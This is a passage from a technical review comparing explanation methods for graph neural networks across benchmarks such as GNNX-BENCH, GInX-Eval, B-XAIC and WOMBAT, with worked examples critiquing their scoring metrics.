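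On graph classification, SubgraphX had the best average rank across GNNs in both plausibility and fidelity. The best explainer still varied by task. For plausibility, it was SubgraphX on Grid and House-Color, PGExplainer on Grid-House, and a gradient method on Stars. On node classification, GNNExplainer had the best average rank, while SubgraphX's AUROC on Shapes stayed between 0.48 and 0.51, no better than random weights.

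The type of GNN mattered about as much as the explainer. On Grid, the simplest task, PGExplainer's AUROC ranged from 0.295 on a GIN to 0.935 on a Cheb network. GNNExplainer's ranged from 0.327 to 0.813 and SubgraphX's from 0.648 to 0.897. RG-Explainer's ranged from 0.089, where it ranked the grid below the background, to 0.998, where it identified the grid almost perfectly. Among the graph classifiers, GCNs were the easiest to explain and GINs the hardest. Longa and colleagues suggest this may be because researchers developed most explainers on GCNs.

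These rankings overstate how useful an explainer would be for building a global rule. A global explainer would receive subgraphs from both classes, but for each combination of GNN and explainer, the team counted only the class with the better score. On House-Color, PGExplainer had an AUROC of 0.99 on one class and 0.03 on the other for the same GNN, and the ranking used the 0.99.

The team also discarded explanations whose largest and smallest weights differed by less than 0.001. This left PGExplainer without a score for six of the eight GNNs on House-Color. A global explainer cannot simply skip such cases, and applying a threshold to nearly equal weights would make its choice of edges almost arbitrary.

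Even a planted motif can be the wrong standard for judging an explanation. The random part of a Grid graph contains no squares, so a GNN can recognise the class from one square of the grid. An explainer that gave the four nodes of that square a high weight and every other node the same low weight would have found all the evidence the GNN needed. Its AUROC would be only (4 + 5 × 0.5)/9, or 0.72, because the expected answer is all nine nodes of the grid.

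### Sufficiency, necessity and retraining on real data

In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) tested seven explainers on nine real graph classification datasets, which included molecules, proteins, film casts, online discussions and sentences from film reviews. Their default GNN was a GCN. RCExplainer, one of the seven, looks for edges that strongly affect the prediction when removed and that stay the same when the graph changes slightly.

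The team measured sufficiency on each explainer's highest-scoring edges. No explainer was best on every dataset. RCExplainer, for example, did very well on MUTAG but poorly on the film casts and review sentences. The team recommended RCExplainer and GNNExplainer overall. A separate comparison on test graphs included only explainers that learn from a training set, and PGExplainer was consistently worse than the others.

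GNNExplainer has an advantage on this test, since its objective rewards sufficiency directly. Adding edges to an explanation sometimes made it less sufficient, as with PGExplainer on MUTAG. An edge's effect depends on which other edges are present, and a single score per edge cannot represent that dependence.

Necessity was low for explanations of up to ten edges, especially on datasets with large graphs. Most of these explainers are not designed to find necessary edges, but methods designed to find them also had trouble. When Kosan and colleagues used RCExplainer to find edges whose removal would change the prediction, it failed on 40% of the graphs in Mutagenicity, 91% in AIDS (molecules labelled by activity against HIV) and 96% in Proteins. Many graphs may contain more evidence for the predicted class than a small subgraph can hold. A GNN that predicts one class by default would also produce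 this result.

The team also trained new GNNs on altered datasets and divided their accuracy by that of the original:

- Reproducibility⁺ uses a GNN trained only on the explanations.
- Reproducibility⁻ uses a GNN trained on what remains after removing them.

Reproducibility⁺ generally rose with the number of edges but seldom reached 1. Reproducibility⁻ stayed close to 1 even when Kosan and colleagues removed the edges that the explainers ranked highest. They concluded that the explainers hardly capture the real cause of the predictions.

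The test does not fully support that conclusion, because retraining produces a different GNN. Suppose the original GNN relies only on nitro groups, but fused rings also predict the class. Even if an explainer correctly identifies every nitro group, a GNN trained on the graphs with those groups removed can learn to use the rings instead, and Reproducibility⁻ stays high. The result does show that the explanations leave out many patterns related to the class, but not whether the original GNN used those patterns.

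The benchmark provides little evidence about SubgraphX. Explaining 435 Mutagenicity graphs took 26.5 hours, and the full dataset would have taken about 11 days, so Kosan and colleagues ran SubgraphX only on test graphs. Its Reproducibility⁺ on MUTAG fell from 1.08 with four edges to 0.11 with five and returned to 1.08 with seven. They call these results unreliable.

### Low scores caused by unfamiliar graphs

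Sufficiency and necessity scores can also be low because the fragments and damaged graphs used for testing are unlike anything in the GNN's training data (the out-of-distribution problem).

Longa and colleagues showed how serious this can be on the Stars dataset. They gave their trained GNNs graphs that consisted only of one, two, three or four separate stars, with no random graph attached. These are the exact planted answers, so each should be a perfect explanation. Every GNN put all four graphs in the class for three or four stars, so a perfect explainer would fail the sufficiency test on graphs with one or two stars. The researchers traced part of the problem to these GNNs adding up the node vectors, which makes the output depend on the number of nodes.

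Removing edges can also produce unrealistic graphs. Real molecules rarely consist of disconnected pieces, but when RCExplainer removed edges to change the GNN's prediction on Mutagenicity molecules, only 70 of the resulting graphs were connected. Kosan and colleagues expected 233, based on the original data.

*GINX-EVAL* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) tested a faithfulness score by applying it to deliberately good and bad explanations. The score is 1 minus the average change in the class probability when the GNN receives only the explanation. The Truth baseline marks the known motif, Inverse marks everything except the motif, and Random assigns random weights. Truth scored only about 0.5 on four of the five datasets with known motifs. Random had the highest score on BA-2Motifs, and Inverse was by far the best on MNISTbin, a dataset of handwritten digits turned into graphs.

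A low score in these rankings could result from a bad explanation or from an odd input. The GNNs may not have used the planted motifs, in which case Truth's low score would be correct, or they may have used the motifs but failed to detect them in isolation. The order of the explainers also changed when the team set the weights of unwanted edges to zero instead of deleting them, although the explanations were the same.

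### GInX-Eval: fine-tuning before scoring

To reduce this problem, Amara and colleagues let the GNN get used to the damaged graphs before they tested it. Their procedure, GInX-Eval, has four steps:

1. Train a GNN and run an explainer on every graph.
2. Remove the top-ranked fraction t of the explanation's edges from all training and test graphs.
3. Continue training the GNN on the reduced training graphs.
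4. Measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs.

They repeat steps 2 to 4 for fractions from 0.1 to 0.9, starting from the original GNN each time. The score is

GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy after removing fraction t

A high score means the GNN could not make up for the missing edges, so those edges carried information about the class. A second score, EdgeRank, measures whether the most informative edges come first:

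EdgeRank = Σ over t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8 of (1 − t) × [GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t)]

If removing the first 10% of edges raises the error by 0.4, that step adds 0.4 to EdgeRank. If the same rise comes only when the share of edges removed goes from 70% to 80%, it adds 0.12.

The team checked the procedure on BA-HouseGrid, where one class has houses and the other has grids. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell even for Inverse, which removes irrelevant edges first. With fine-tuning, accuracy did not fall for Inverse, but it fell sharply for Truth once 10% of the edges were removed. Fine-tuning therefore removed the error caused by damaged but still informative graphs.

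The main experiments tested a dozen explainers on six datasets. Gradient-based methods usually did badly. GNNExplainer and three less common methods did about as well as the known motifs, but random removal was just as effective on every dataset with known motifs except Benzene. Amara and colleagues conclude that many popular explainers are no better than random. The paper is inconsistent about PGExplainer and RCExplainer. It lists both among the methods that do worse than random removal but later says both perform well on the GInX score.

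Random removal does so well on BA-2Motifs because it damages most of the houses. The team compared the explainers on this dataset with 30% of each graph's edges removed. A house has six edges, so the probability that all six survive random removal is about 0.7⁶, or 0.12. Random removal therefore damages about 88% of the houses, and a perfect explainer could damage only slightly more. The scores can still differ if the fine-tuned GNN recognises partly damaged houses.

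An explainer thus scores well on GInX-Eval if removing the edges it selects damages the motif, and removing one edge may be enough. A global explainer needs the whole motif, or at least the same recognisable part of it each time. An explanation with one edge from the house motif and several from the background could do well on GInX-Eval and still be useless for building a rule.

The objection to retraining on the remaining edges also applies to GInX-Eval, since the fine-tuned GNN may switch to evidence that the original did not use. On MUTAG, accuracy was still 85% after half the edges were removed at random. The paper recommends GInX-Eval for checking other scores and known motifs, but not for routine use, because it requires too much computation.

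### Scores on ten datasets in 2026

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, compared six existing explainers with their own method, SeeExplainer, on ten real datasets. They trained a GIN and a GCN for each one. Their score is Fidelity+ minus Fidelity−, averaged over explanations that leave out between 50% and 90% of the graph. The prediction on the full graph cancels out, which leaves

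score = f(explanation alone) − f(graph without the explanation)

A score near zero means that the GNN is about equally confident in the class whether it receives the explanation or the rest of the graph.

Averaged over the ten datasets, PGExplainer scored 9.1 percentage points with the GINs and 6.6 with the GCNs, while GNNExplainer scored 9.4 and 7.6. GNNExplainer beat PGExplainer on seven of the ten datasets with each type of GNN, but not on the same seven. On Mutagenicity, for example, PGExplainer led by 7.8 to 5.5 with the GIN, but GNNExplainer led by 12.7 to 1.3 with the GCN. The strongest existing method, Eig-Search, averaged about 40 points but scored only 6.7 on MUTAG with the GCN.

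An explanation can score low without being bad. In the earlier example of a molecule with two nitro groups, an explanation with only one of them would score just 2 points. The score also tends to penalise small explanations, because it compares them with a remainder up to nine times their size. The GNNs themselves were sometimes inaccurate. On ENZYMES, which has six classes, the GCN was only 33.5% accurate, so most of the predictions to be explained were wrong.

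A close match between two explainers' scores for the GCNs raises doubts about the set-up. GNNExplainer and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity on the input with its activity on a neutral reference, differ by less than 0.7 points on every dataset, even though they work in quite different ways and their scores for the GINs are far apart. Chen and colleagues do not comment on the match. GNNExplainer's masks may have barely moved from their starting values, or the two methods may have shared some step that determined which edges to keep.

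SeeExplainer had the highest score on all ten datasets with both types of GNN, averaging 69 points for the GINs and 66 for the GCNs. It groups neighbouring edges into clusters and removes each cluster in turn. It then keeps the clusters, and the edges between them, whose removal lowers the prediction by more than removing a single edge does on average.

The comparison favours SeeExplainer because it sets its own explanation size. The other methods had to leave out up to 90% of each graph, while SeeExplainer could apparently keep any amount, and its score hardly changes with the required sparsity. Chen and colleagues do not report how large its explanations were, so it is unclear how much of its lead comes from their size.

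### GNNExplainer on particle tracks

Explainers can fail in a more basic way when researchers apply them to a working scientific model. NuGraph2 is a GNN that classifies energy deposits in liquid-argon neutrino detectors by the type of particle that left them, with 95% accuracy. Each node is a deposit, and a geometric algorithm joins nearby deposits into triangles, so the edges have no direct physical meaning.

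In *NuGraph2 with Explainability*, Voetberg, Grizzi and colleagues (2025) adapted GNNExplainer to NuGraph2. They optimised six masks together, two for each of the detector's three planes of wires. Besides the basic version, they tried one version for each of the five particle classes, one for correctly classified nodes and one for misclassified nodes. To understand the GNN's errors, they chose 16 graphs on which it did especially badly.

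On the example event with reported scores, all eight versions had a Fidelity+ and a Fidelity− between 0.948 and 0.962. This means the prediction collapsed both when the explanation was removed and when only the explanation remained. A good explanation has a high Fidelity+ but a Fidelity− close to zero. The masks gave nearly all edges similar weights, and Voetberg and colleagues judged the explanations unusable for this model.

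They suspected that the graphs contain too many redundant edges, and the GNN did perform equally well when they limited the number of edges per node. But redundancy alone does not explain the scores. If many edges were dispensable, the GNN should often make the same prediction without the explanation, which would lower Fidelity+. A GNN that performs poorly on heavily masked graphs could produce high values for both scores, but the team did not test this.

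The study shows that an accurate GNN and a working optimiser do not guarantee a usable subgraph. It used only variants of GNNExplainer and a few difficult graphs, so its results do not establish that local explainers in general fail on such data.

### Unstable subgraphs and global rules

If an explainer produces different subgraphs each time it runs, a global explainer that uses them also gets different input. Kosan and colleagues measured this variation by running each explainer with three random seeds on the same GCN and keeping the ten highest-scoring edges per graph. They compared the runs by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both explanations divided by the number in at least one.

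The table gives the average over the three pairs of runs. The last column is a rough estimate of the overlap between two random sets of ten edges in a graph of average size.

| Dataset | PGExplainer | GNNExplainer | TAGExplainer | CF² | RCExplainer | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| MUTAG | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
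| NCI1 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| AIDS | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Proteins | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.88 | 0.07 |
| IMDB-B | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.05 |

RCExplainer was the most stable on every dataset except Mutagenicity, and GNNExplainer was usually the least stable. On Mutagenicity, two GNNExplainer runs shared about six of their ten edges, while two PGExplainer runs shared about eight. High stability is less impressive on AIDS because its molecules have only 16 edges on average, and any two sets of ten edges from a molecule that size must overlap.

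Kosan and colleagues also compared explanations of the GCN with explanations of three other types of GNN. For GNNExplainer, switching to another GNN changed the explanations about as much as changing the seed did. The average overlap under the two changes differed by less than 0.02 on four of the six datasets. For PGExplainer on MUTAG, explanations of different GNNs overlapped more (0.61) than explanations of the same GNN with different seeds (0.52). If two global rules built from such explanations differ, the difference could come from the explainer's seed rather than from the GNNs.

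Edge overlap is only a rough guide to a rule's stability. Suppose two explanations of a molecule both contain a nitro group and the bond that attaches it, but their other seven edges are different. Their similarity is 3/17, or 0.18, yet a rule based on the presence of a nitro group would give the same result for both. Two explanations that share nine of their ten edges have a similarity of 9/11, or 0.82, but if one of them lacks a nitrogen–oxygen bond, only the other contains the full nitro group.

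GNNExplainer selected different edges from run to run, but the sufficiency of its explanations changed little. Kosan and colleagues infer that many graphs have several explanations of similar quality. Any of them might be enough for a person who wants to understand one prediction, but how the explainer chooses among them matters for a global rule.

Suppose every class 1 graph contains both a house and a grid, class 0 graphs contain neither, and the GNN predicts class 1 when either motif is present. PGExplainer uses one network for all graphs, so it might return houses everywhere with one seed and grids everywhere with another. A global explainer would then learn the rule "house" from the first run and "grid" from the second. Either rule would match the GNN on every graph in this dataset but fail on a new graph that contained only the other motif. GNNExplainer optimises a separate mask for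 each graph, so a single run might return houses from some graphs and grids from others, and a global explainer could then learn the correct rule, "house or grid". Variation between graphs can therefore make a collection of explanations more representative. Pooling PGExplainer's subgraphs from several seeds might have a similar benefit, but it would also add more background edges.

Disagreement between repeated runs also gives a lower limit on the number of missed motifs. If the GNN uses a nitro group in each of 100 molecules and two runs disagree about 30 of them, then for each of those 30, one of the runs must have missed the group. The miss rate, averaged over the two runs, is therefore at least 15%. Runs that agree can still both miss the same motif in the same graphs. Finding errors that all runs share requires a dataset for which researchers know the correct rule.

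## Two tests with known answers: B-XAIC and WOMBAT

An explainer that misses a planted motif may be right, because the GNN may have learned to use something else. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer raised this objection to plausibility scores in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021). Two newer benchmarks are meant to address it. B-XAIC uses rules so simple that most GNNs should learn them, and WOMBAT uses networks whose rules the researchers wrote into the weights by hand.

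### When missing the motif is correct

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the pitfalls that Faber and colleagues found in synthetic benchmarks:

- Bias term: a GNN may predict class 0 by default and switch to class 1 only when it finds motif B. If the benchmark planted motif A in class 0, no explainer can find A, because the GNN does not use it.
- Redundant evidence: part of a motif may be enough for the prediction, so an explainer that highlights only that part is correct.
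- Trivial explanation: a simple recipe, such as highlighting a node's nearest neighbours, may match the planted answer. An explainer can then score well without showing anything about the GNN.

*DT+GNN* (2022) gives an example of the bias term. DT+GNN is a GNN built from decision trees, so people can read what it has learned. On a dataset where each graph contains either a house or a cycle, it learned only what a house is and treated cycles as "not houses". Its explanations marked the right nodes for houses but not for cycles. A benchmark would count the cycle explanations as errors, although nothing in the cycle had caused the prediction. On another task, DT+GNN could pick out the nodes of a cycle by checking whether they had a neighbour with exactly two connections, so most of the cycle was redundant.

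A plausibility score can be too high as well as too low. Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, trained two GNNs to recognise the motif in a graph. In the first GNN's training set, the type of motif was unrelated to the rest of the graph. In the second's, the two were correlated, so the GNN could use the rest of the graph as a shortcut. PGExplainer gave similar explanations for both GNNs, and these closely matched the motifs in both cases. Nobody knows exactly how much the second GNN relied on the shortcut, but its explanations should have shown some sign of it.

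### B-XAIC: seven rules on real molecules

In *B-XAIC Dataset*, Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025) used seven explicit rules to label 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a public database of drug-like compounds. They also marked the atoms and bonds that each rule refers to. In their 2026 revision, they tested 16 explainers. The table describes the tasks and shows how well a GIN, the best of their GNNs, learned them. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

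| A molecule is positive if it contains | Positive molecules | Molecules with nothing to highlight | Atoms in the motif, where present | GIN macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boron | 2.2% | 97.8% | 4% | 99.5% |
| Phosphorus | 13.2% | 86.8% | 4% | 99.9% |
| Any halogen | 55.9% | 44.1% | 6% | 99.9% |
| Indole (a benzene ring fused to a pyrrole ring) | 36.8% | 63.2% | 31% | 98.2% |
| A PAINS pattern | 32.9% | 67.1% | 34% | 91.9% |
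| More than four rings | 30.1% | 1.3% | 64% | 99.5% |
| A ring with more than six atoms | 5.7% | 94.3% | 27% | 70.0% |

PAINS, or pan-assay interference compounds, often cause false positives in drug screening. Chemists identify them using a list of 480 structural patterns. In the ring-counting task, a molecule with three rings is negative but still has rings to highlight, because the GNN has to count them.

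### One score for finding the motif and one for its absence

When a molecule contains the motif, Proszewska and colleagues use AUROC to measure whether its atoms or bonds rank above the others. When nothing should stand out, AUROC is undefined, so they check for outliers instead. Let Q₁ and Q₃ be the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the weights. A molecule passes if every weight lies between

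Q₁ − 1.5 (Q₃ − Q₁) and Q₃ + 1.5 (Q₃ − Q₁)

Suppose nine atoms have weights of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.60. Q₁ is 0.12 and Q₃ is 0.18, so the limits are 0.03 and 0.27. The molecule fails because one atom's weight, 0.60, is above the upper limit. If that atom's weight were 0.25, the molecule would pass. The score is the share of molecules that pass.

Multiplying all the weights by a constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change the result. This makes explainers with different scales comparable, but it also means a tiny difference can count as an outlier if the other weights are nearly equal. A molecule also fails the test if one of its weights is unusually low, even though a low weight would not create a false highlight.

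The test can also miss large false highlights. If an explainer gives 10 of 30 atoms a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0, then Q₁ is 0, Q₃ is 1 and no atom is an outlier. The molecule passes even though a third of it is highlighted. If only five atoms have a weight of 1, Q₁ and Q₃ are both 0, so those five are outliers and the molecule fails.

### Results on B-XAIC

The table gives average scores across tasks for explanations of the GIN. "Absent" is the share of molecules that pass the outlier test, and "present" is the AUROC on molecules with something to find. The bond scores leave out the three tasks that concern single atoms.

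| Explainer | Atoms, absent | Atoms, present | Bonds, absent | Bonds, present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 | about 0.60 |
| PGExplainer | – | – | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| SubgraphX | 0.94 | 0.74 | – | – |
| PGMExplainer | 0.98 | 0.76 | – | – |
| Saliency | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.41 | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
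| Deconvolution | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

The last four are gradient methods. PGMExplainer changes parts of the graph and fits a statistical model to the effect on predictions.

PGExplainer, which supplies GLGExplainer's subgraphs, had the best score for finding the right bonds but the worst for molecules without a motif. It gave at least one bond an unusual weight in 98% of those molecules. Its AUROC of 0.72 is also far from complete recovery of the motifs, although it is better than its below-chance result on a GIN in the house-and-grid experiments of Longa and colleagues.

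SubgraphX scores much better on molecules without a motif, at 0.94, but this may be because the test doesn't catch large highlights. If the benchmark gave the atoms SubgraphX selects a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, any selection of about a quarter to three quarters of the atoms would pass.

Proszewska and colleagues identify three failure modes. First, methods based on sensitivity, including most gradient methods, cannot represent the absence of a motif well. The GNN's output is always more sensitive to some atoms than to others, so some atoms stand out even when none matters. Second, a method's atom and bond scores can contradict each other. Deconvolution usually gave the atoms of a motif-free molecule even weights but singled out some of its bonds. Third, some explainers return weights so close to 0 or 1 that moving the threshold changes little. GraphMask, which learns what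 messages between nodes the GNN can do without, passed the outlier test for bonds on 31% of molecules with a strict limit and on only 37% with a limit three times as wide.

For other explainers, the score depends considerably on the choice of limit. GNNExplainer's score for atoms rises from 0.36 to 0.98 when the multiplier in the formula goes from 1 to 3. The ranking of explainers is more stable. PGExplainer stays last for bonds at every setting, so its low score is not due to the usual multiplier of 1.5.

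### How far B-XAIC answers the objection

These scores are evidence about the explainers only if the GIN uses the marked atoms. Proszewska and colleagues tested this by replacing those atoms with carbon and keeping the original labels. The GIN's F1 score fell from nearly 100% to below 1% for boron, phosphorus and halogens, and from 99% to 9% for indole. For PAINS, it fell only from 94% to 40%, so the GIN still recognised many of those molecules from other features.

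Replacing the atoms of an indole with carbon changes only the nitrogen, because the other eight atoms are already carbon. The result therefore shows that the GIN depends on the nitrogen, but not that it depends on all nine atoms. The redundant-evidence problem can arise here too. If the GIN identifies indole from the nitrogen and a few neighbours, an explainer that highlights only those atoms is correct, but its AUROC will be too low.

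The team also tested the GIN on molecules from another database and on random combinations of atoms, most of them chemically impossible. It detected single atoms and indoles with 98% to 100% success, so it had not merely learned which molecules are typical of ChEMBL. When the team scored only explanations of correct predictions, nearly all scores changed by 0.06 or less, so the GIN's errors do not account for the explainers' poor results. The GIN can still make a correct prediction for an unexpected reason, and the team acknowledges that they cannot rule this out.

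The large-ring task is the least trustworthy. The paper states that the GIN's F1 exceeds 92% on every task, but this is weighted F1, which gives common classes more weight. On large rings, a model that always predicted "no" would reach about 91.6%, and the GIN reached 93.0%. Together with its macro-F1 of 70%, this implies an F1 of about 44% for molecules that contain a large ring. Message-passing networks are known to have trouble measuring cycles. An explainer that fails to highlight a large ring may therefore be describing this GIN accurately.

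The quality of the GNN also mattered in the other ring task, ring counting, where the correlation between a GNN's performance and the quality of its atom explanations was 0.93 across the types of GNN tested. For the single-atom tasks, the correlation was close to zero, probably because almost every GNN learned them.

### WOMBAT: rules written into the weights

*WOMBAT*, released in October 2026 by a team that includes two of B-XAIC's creators, avoids training altogether. Its 14 networks each detect one chemical motif, and the team set all their weights by hand. The message from atom i to a neighbouring atom j is

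mᵢⱼ = ReLU(xᵢ W_from) ⊙ ReLU(xⱼ W_to) ⊙ ReLU(eᵢⱼ W_bond)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ describe the atoms and eᵢⱼ describes the bond. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and ⊙ multiplies the three vectors entry by entry. An entry of the message is positive only if the sender, the receiver and the bond all have the required properties. Atom j then adds up its messages and a bias b:

zⱼ = ReLU(b + Σ over neighbours i of mᵢⱼ)

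To detect a nitrogen with single bonds to at least four carbons, the weights are set so that each carbon sending a message to the nitrogen over a single bond contributes 1, and all other messages contribute 0. With b = −3, four carbons give ReLU(4 − 3) = 1 and three carbons give 0. Later layers combine these small features into larger ones, and the largest motif takes seven layers.

The last step has to check whether any atom has all the required final features. Let pᵢ be the product of atom i's final features, which is positive only if all of them are. The team built two versions of this step, called readouts:

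r₁ = the largest pᵢ over all atoms

r₂ = ReLU(1 − Π over atoms of ReLU(1 − pᵢ))

On ordinary molecules, r₂ is exactly 1 if the motif is present and 0 if it is not. The value of r₁ can exceed 1.

The team tested every network on more than five million molecules without its motif, including some chosen because they share many small fragments with it. The number of test molecules that contain the motif ranged from 24 for the rarest motif to about five million for the most common. No network made an error. This is much stronger evidence than exists for any trained GNN in the earlier benchmarks, though it is not a mathematical proof. Anyone can also read the rule from the weights.

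### Scores on the hand-built networks

For each motif, the team ran the explainers on up to 10,000 molecules with it and 10,000 without it. They limited the slower methods, Shapley value sampling and SubgraphX, to 100 molecules per class. Shapley value sampling estimates each atom's share of the prediction by adding atoms in random orders. The table shows the average AUROC for atoms over the 14 motifs.

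| Explainer | Readout r₁ | Readout r₂ |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Input × Gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |

GNNExplainer and PGExplainer scored exactly 0.500 on 13 of the 14 motifs because they gave every atom the same weight, not because they ranked the atoms randomly. Both did well only on the remaining motif, a carbon atom with one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a bond to another atom.

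PGExplainer struggles partly because zero vectors, which it cannot tell apart, are common in these networks. It was also hard to train. The team searched for better settings on a simple motif that PGExplainer had missed, but when they repeated the best run seven times, it succeeded only once. For GNNExplainer, they tried 50,000 combinations of settings on a single molecule, and none worked. They suspected that the networks' abrupt switch between 0 and 1 caused this, but a version that replaced products with minimums did not help.

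Nearly every explanation of a molecule without the motif passed the outlier test. PGExplainer failed once in 140,000 cases, which appears to be the reverse of its result on B-XAIC. However, an explainer that gives every atom the same weight always passes, whether or not the motif is present. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer therefore score well on molecules without the motif as a consequence of their failure on molecules that contain it.

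### Same predictions, different explanations

Changing the readout lowered saliency's AUROC from 0.972 to 0.500, although the networks still classified every molecule the same way. With r₂, very small changes in the input leave the output at 1, so the gradients are zero. With r₁, the gradient reaches only the copy of the motif with the largest value, so any other copies get no credit, though one copy would be enough for GLGExplainer.

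Integrated Gradients avoids the flat region by starting from an empty input, with all features at zero, and increasing them gradually. For feature i it computes

IGᵢ = xᵢ ∫ from α = 0 to 1 of ∂f(αx)/∂xᵢ dα

The network detects nothing at α = 0 and detects the motif at α = 1, so the path must cross the point where the prediction changes. With r₂, the method ranked the atoms perfectly in every tested molecule for 11 of the 14 motifs. For one of the other three, it failed on 15% of the molecules.

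In one of those failures, it gave a carbon outside the motif a higher score than some atoms inside it. The motif includes a nitrogen, and in this molecule the nitrogen has four carbon neighbours, one of them outside the motif. The network has one set of features for a nitrogen with three carbons and another for one with four, and it finds the motif in both cases. Removing the extra carbon therefore does not change the prediction. But on the way from zero to full strength, each message is the product of three features at strength α, so the four-carbon feature equals

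ReLU(4α³ − 3)

It becomes positive only when α passes about 0.91. Near that point, the extra carbon helps reach the threshold, and Integrated Gradients credits it for this temporary effect.

The team then built a network that makes the effect common. It detects the same carbon–oxygen motif, but extra layers involve neighbouring atoms as they pass the signals along. The rule is unchanged on one-hot inputs, which the benchmark uses to encode real molecules. Explanations of the original network were perfect for all 9,999 molecules tested. For the altered network, the average AUROC was still 0.97, but only 7.6% of the explanations were perfect.

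PGExplainer was just as sensitive to the network's design. For one version of the network, it explained every molecule perfectly. For another, which moves the final signal from the motif's carbon to its neighbours, its average AUROC was 0.983, but only 5% of its explanations were perfect. An AUROC of 0.98 usually means that an atom outside the motif ranks above part of it. If a global explainer received pieces cut out to include the whole motif, those pieces would contain different extra atoms in different molecules, and the clustering step would have to group them as variants of one concept.

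### A network that needs two motifs

The closest counterpart to the house-and-grid task is an extra network that predicts class 1 only if a molecule contains both a bonded fluorine atom and a carbonyl group (a carbon double-bonded to oxygen). It has hand-set weights and uses a standard GNN layer from a public library instead of *WOMBAT*'s own design. It made no errors on about a million molecules.

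Saliency had the highest average AUROC, at 0.79. GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients each scored 0.71, and SubgraphX scored 0.66. PGExplainer gave every edge the same weight and scored 0.50. Saliency explained three of 9,999 molecules perfectly, and the other explainers explained none perfectly.

In an earlier run on fewer molecules, PGExplainer did learn to highlight the carbonyl group, but it left out the fluorine. A systematic miss like this would give a global rule the wrong condition, "carbonyl" instead of "fluorine and carbonyl". The evidence is an inspection of 20 positive and 20 negative molecules, which shows that such a miss can happen but not how often. SubgraphX, whose explanations must be connected, sometimes returned most of the molecule and sometimes only one of the motifs.

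Even with hand-set weights, the right explanation can be ambiguous. In this network, the vector for oxygen is all zeros. Several explainers assigned no importance to the oxygen in the carbonyl group because setting its features to zero changes nothing, but removing the atom would change the prediction. Whether the oxygen counts as important depends on which of these changes the explainer measures.

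The results on this network also show that the outlier test can fail a faithful explanation. Many of the negative molecules contain one of the two motifs, which raises the network's score, but not enough to reach the threshold for class 1. An explanation that highlights the motif can therefore be faithful, yet only 15% of GNNExplainer's explanations of negative molecules passed the test, and 6% of Saliency's. The same problem may affect some B-XAIC molecules, since a benzene ring is part of an indole and may count as partial evidence for one.

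Most GNNs do not multiply sender, receiver and bond features as the ones in *WOMBAT* do, so the explainer failures it found may be rarer or absent elsewhere, and the paper makes no claim about how common they are. None of the 14 motifs contains a ring, because ordinary message passing cannot detect rings reliably. This excludes benzene, indole and the fused rings that matter for mutagenicity. *WOMBAT* advises against using the benchmark to rank explainers. The benchmark is useful for showing that an explainer can fail when the GNN is not at fault, and often for showing why.

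### NICE: a newer explainer on the B-XAIC tasks

Better explainers have appeared since GNNExplainer and PGExplainer. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *NICE* that much of the trouble comes from masking. When an explainer reduces an edge's strength to ρ, it multiplies the edge's message by ρ. This removes information from the message but also makes it smaller, and the loss of size builds up from layer to layer. The GNN's prediction may then change because all the signals are weak, not because a particular edge was important. This happened even when the researchers used the known motifs as explanations.

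NICE replaces part of a message m with random noise ε of the same length:

√ρ m + √(1 − ρ) ε

At ρ = 0 the message is pure noise, and at ρ = 1 it is unchanged. Its expected squared length is the same at every ρ, whereas masking with ρ = 0.3 would cut the squared length to 9% of its original value. NICE searches for the smallest set of restored messages that reliably recovers the original prediction despite the noise. It then scores each edge by how much restoring its message contributed along the way, much as Integrated Gradients does.

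The table gives AUROC for bonds on four B-XAIC tasks, with a GIN as the GNN. ConfExplainer, which adds a confidence estimate to the explanation, was the strongest existing method overall.

| Explainer | Indole | PAINS | More than four rings | Large ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.653 |
| PGExplainer | 0.638 | 0.644 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| ConfExplainer | 0.717 | 0.699 | 0.755 | 0.707 |
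| NICE | 0.829 | 0.765 | 0.832 | 0.842 |

On average, NICE scores 0.82, PGExplainer 0.65 and random weights 0.50, so NICE closes about half of the gap between PGExplainer and a perfect ranking. It still misses many of the correct bonds. In the NICE team's test, the top 30% of bonds included 77% of the indole bonds and 62% of the PAINS bonds. For ring counting, they included only 44% of the ring bonds, but rings make up about 62% of all bonds in that task, so even a perfect explainer could fit only about half of them in the top 30%.

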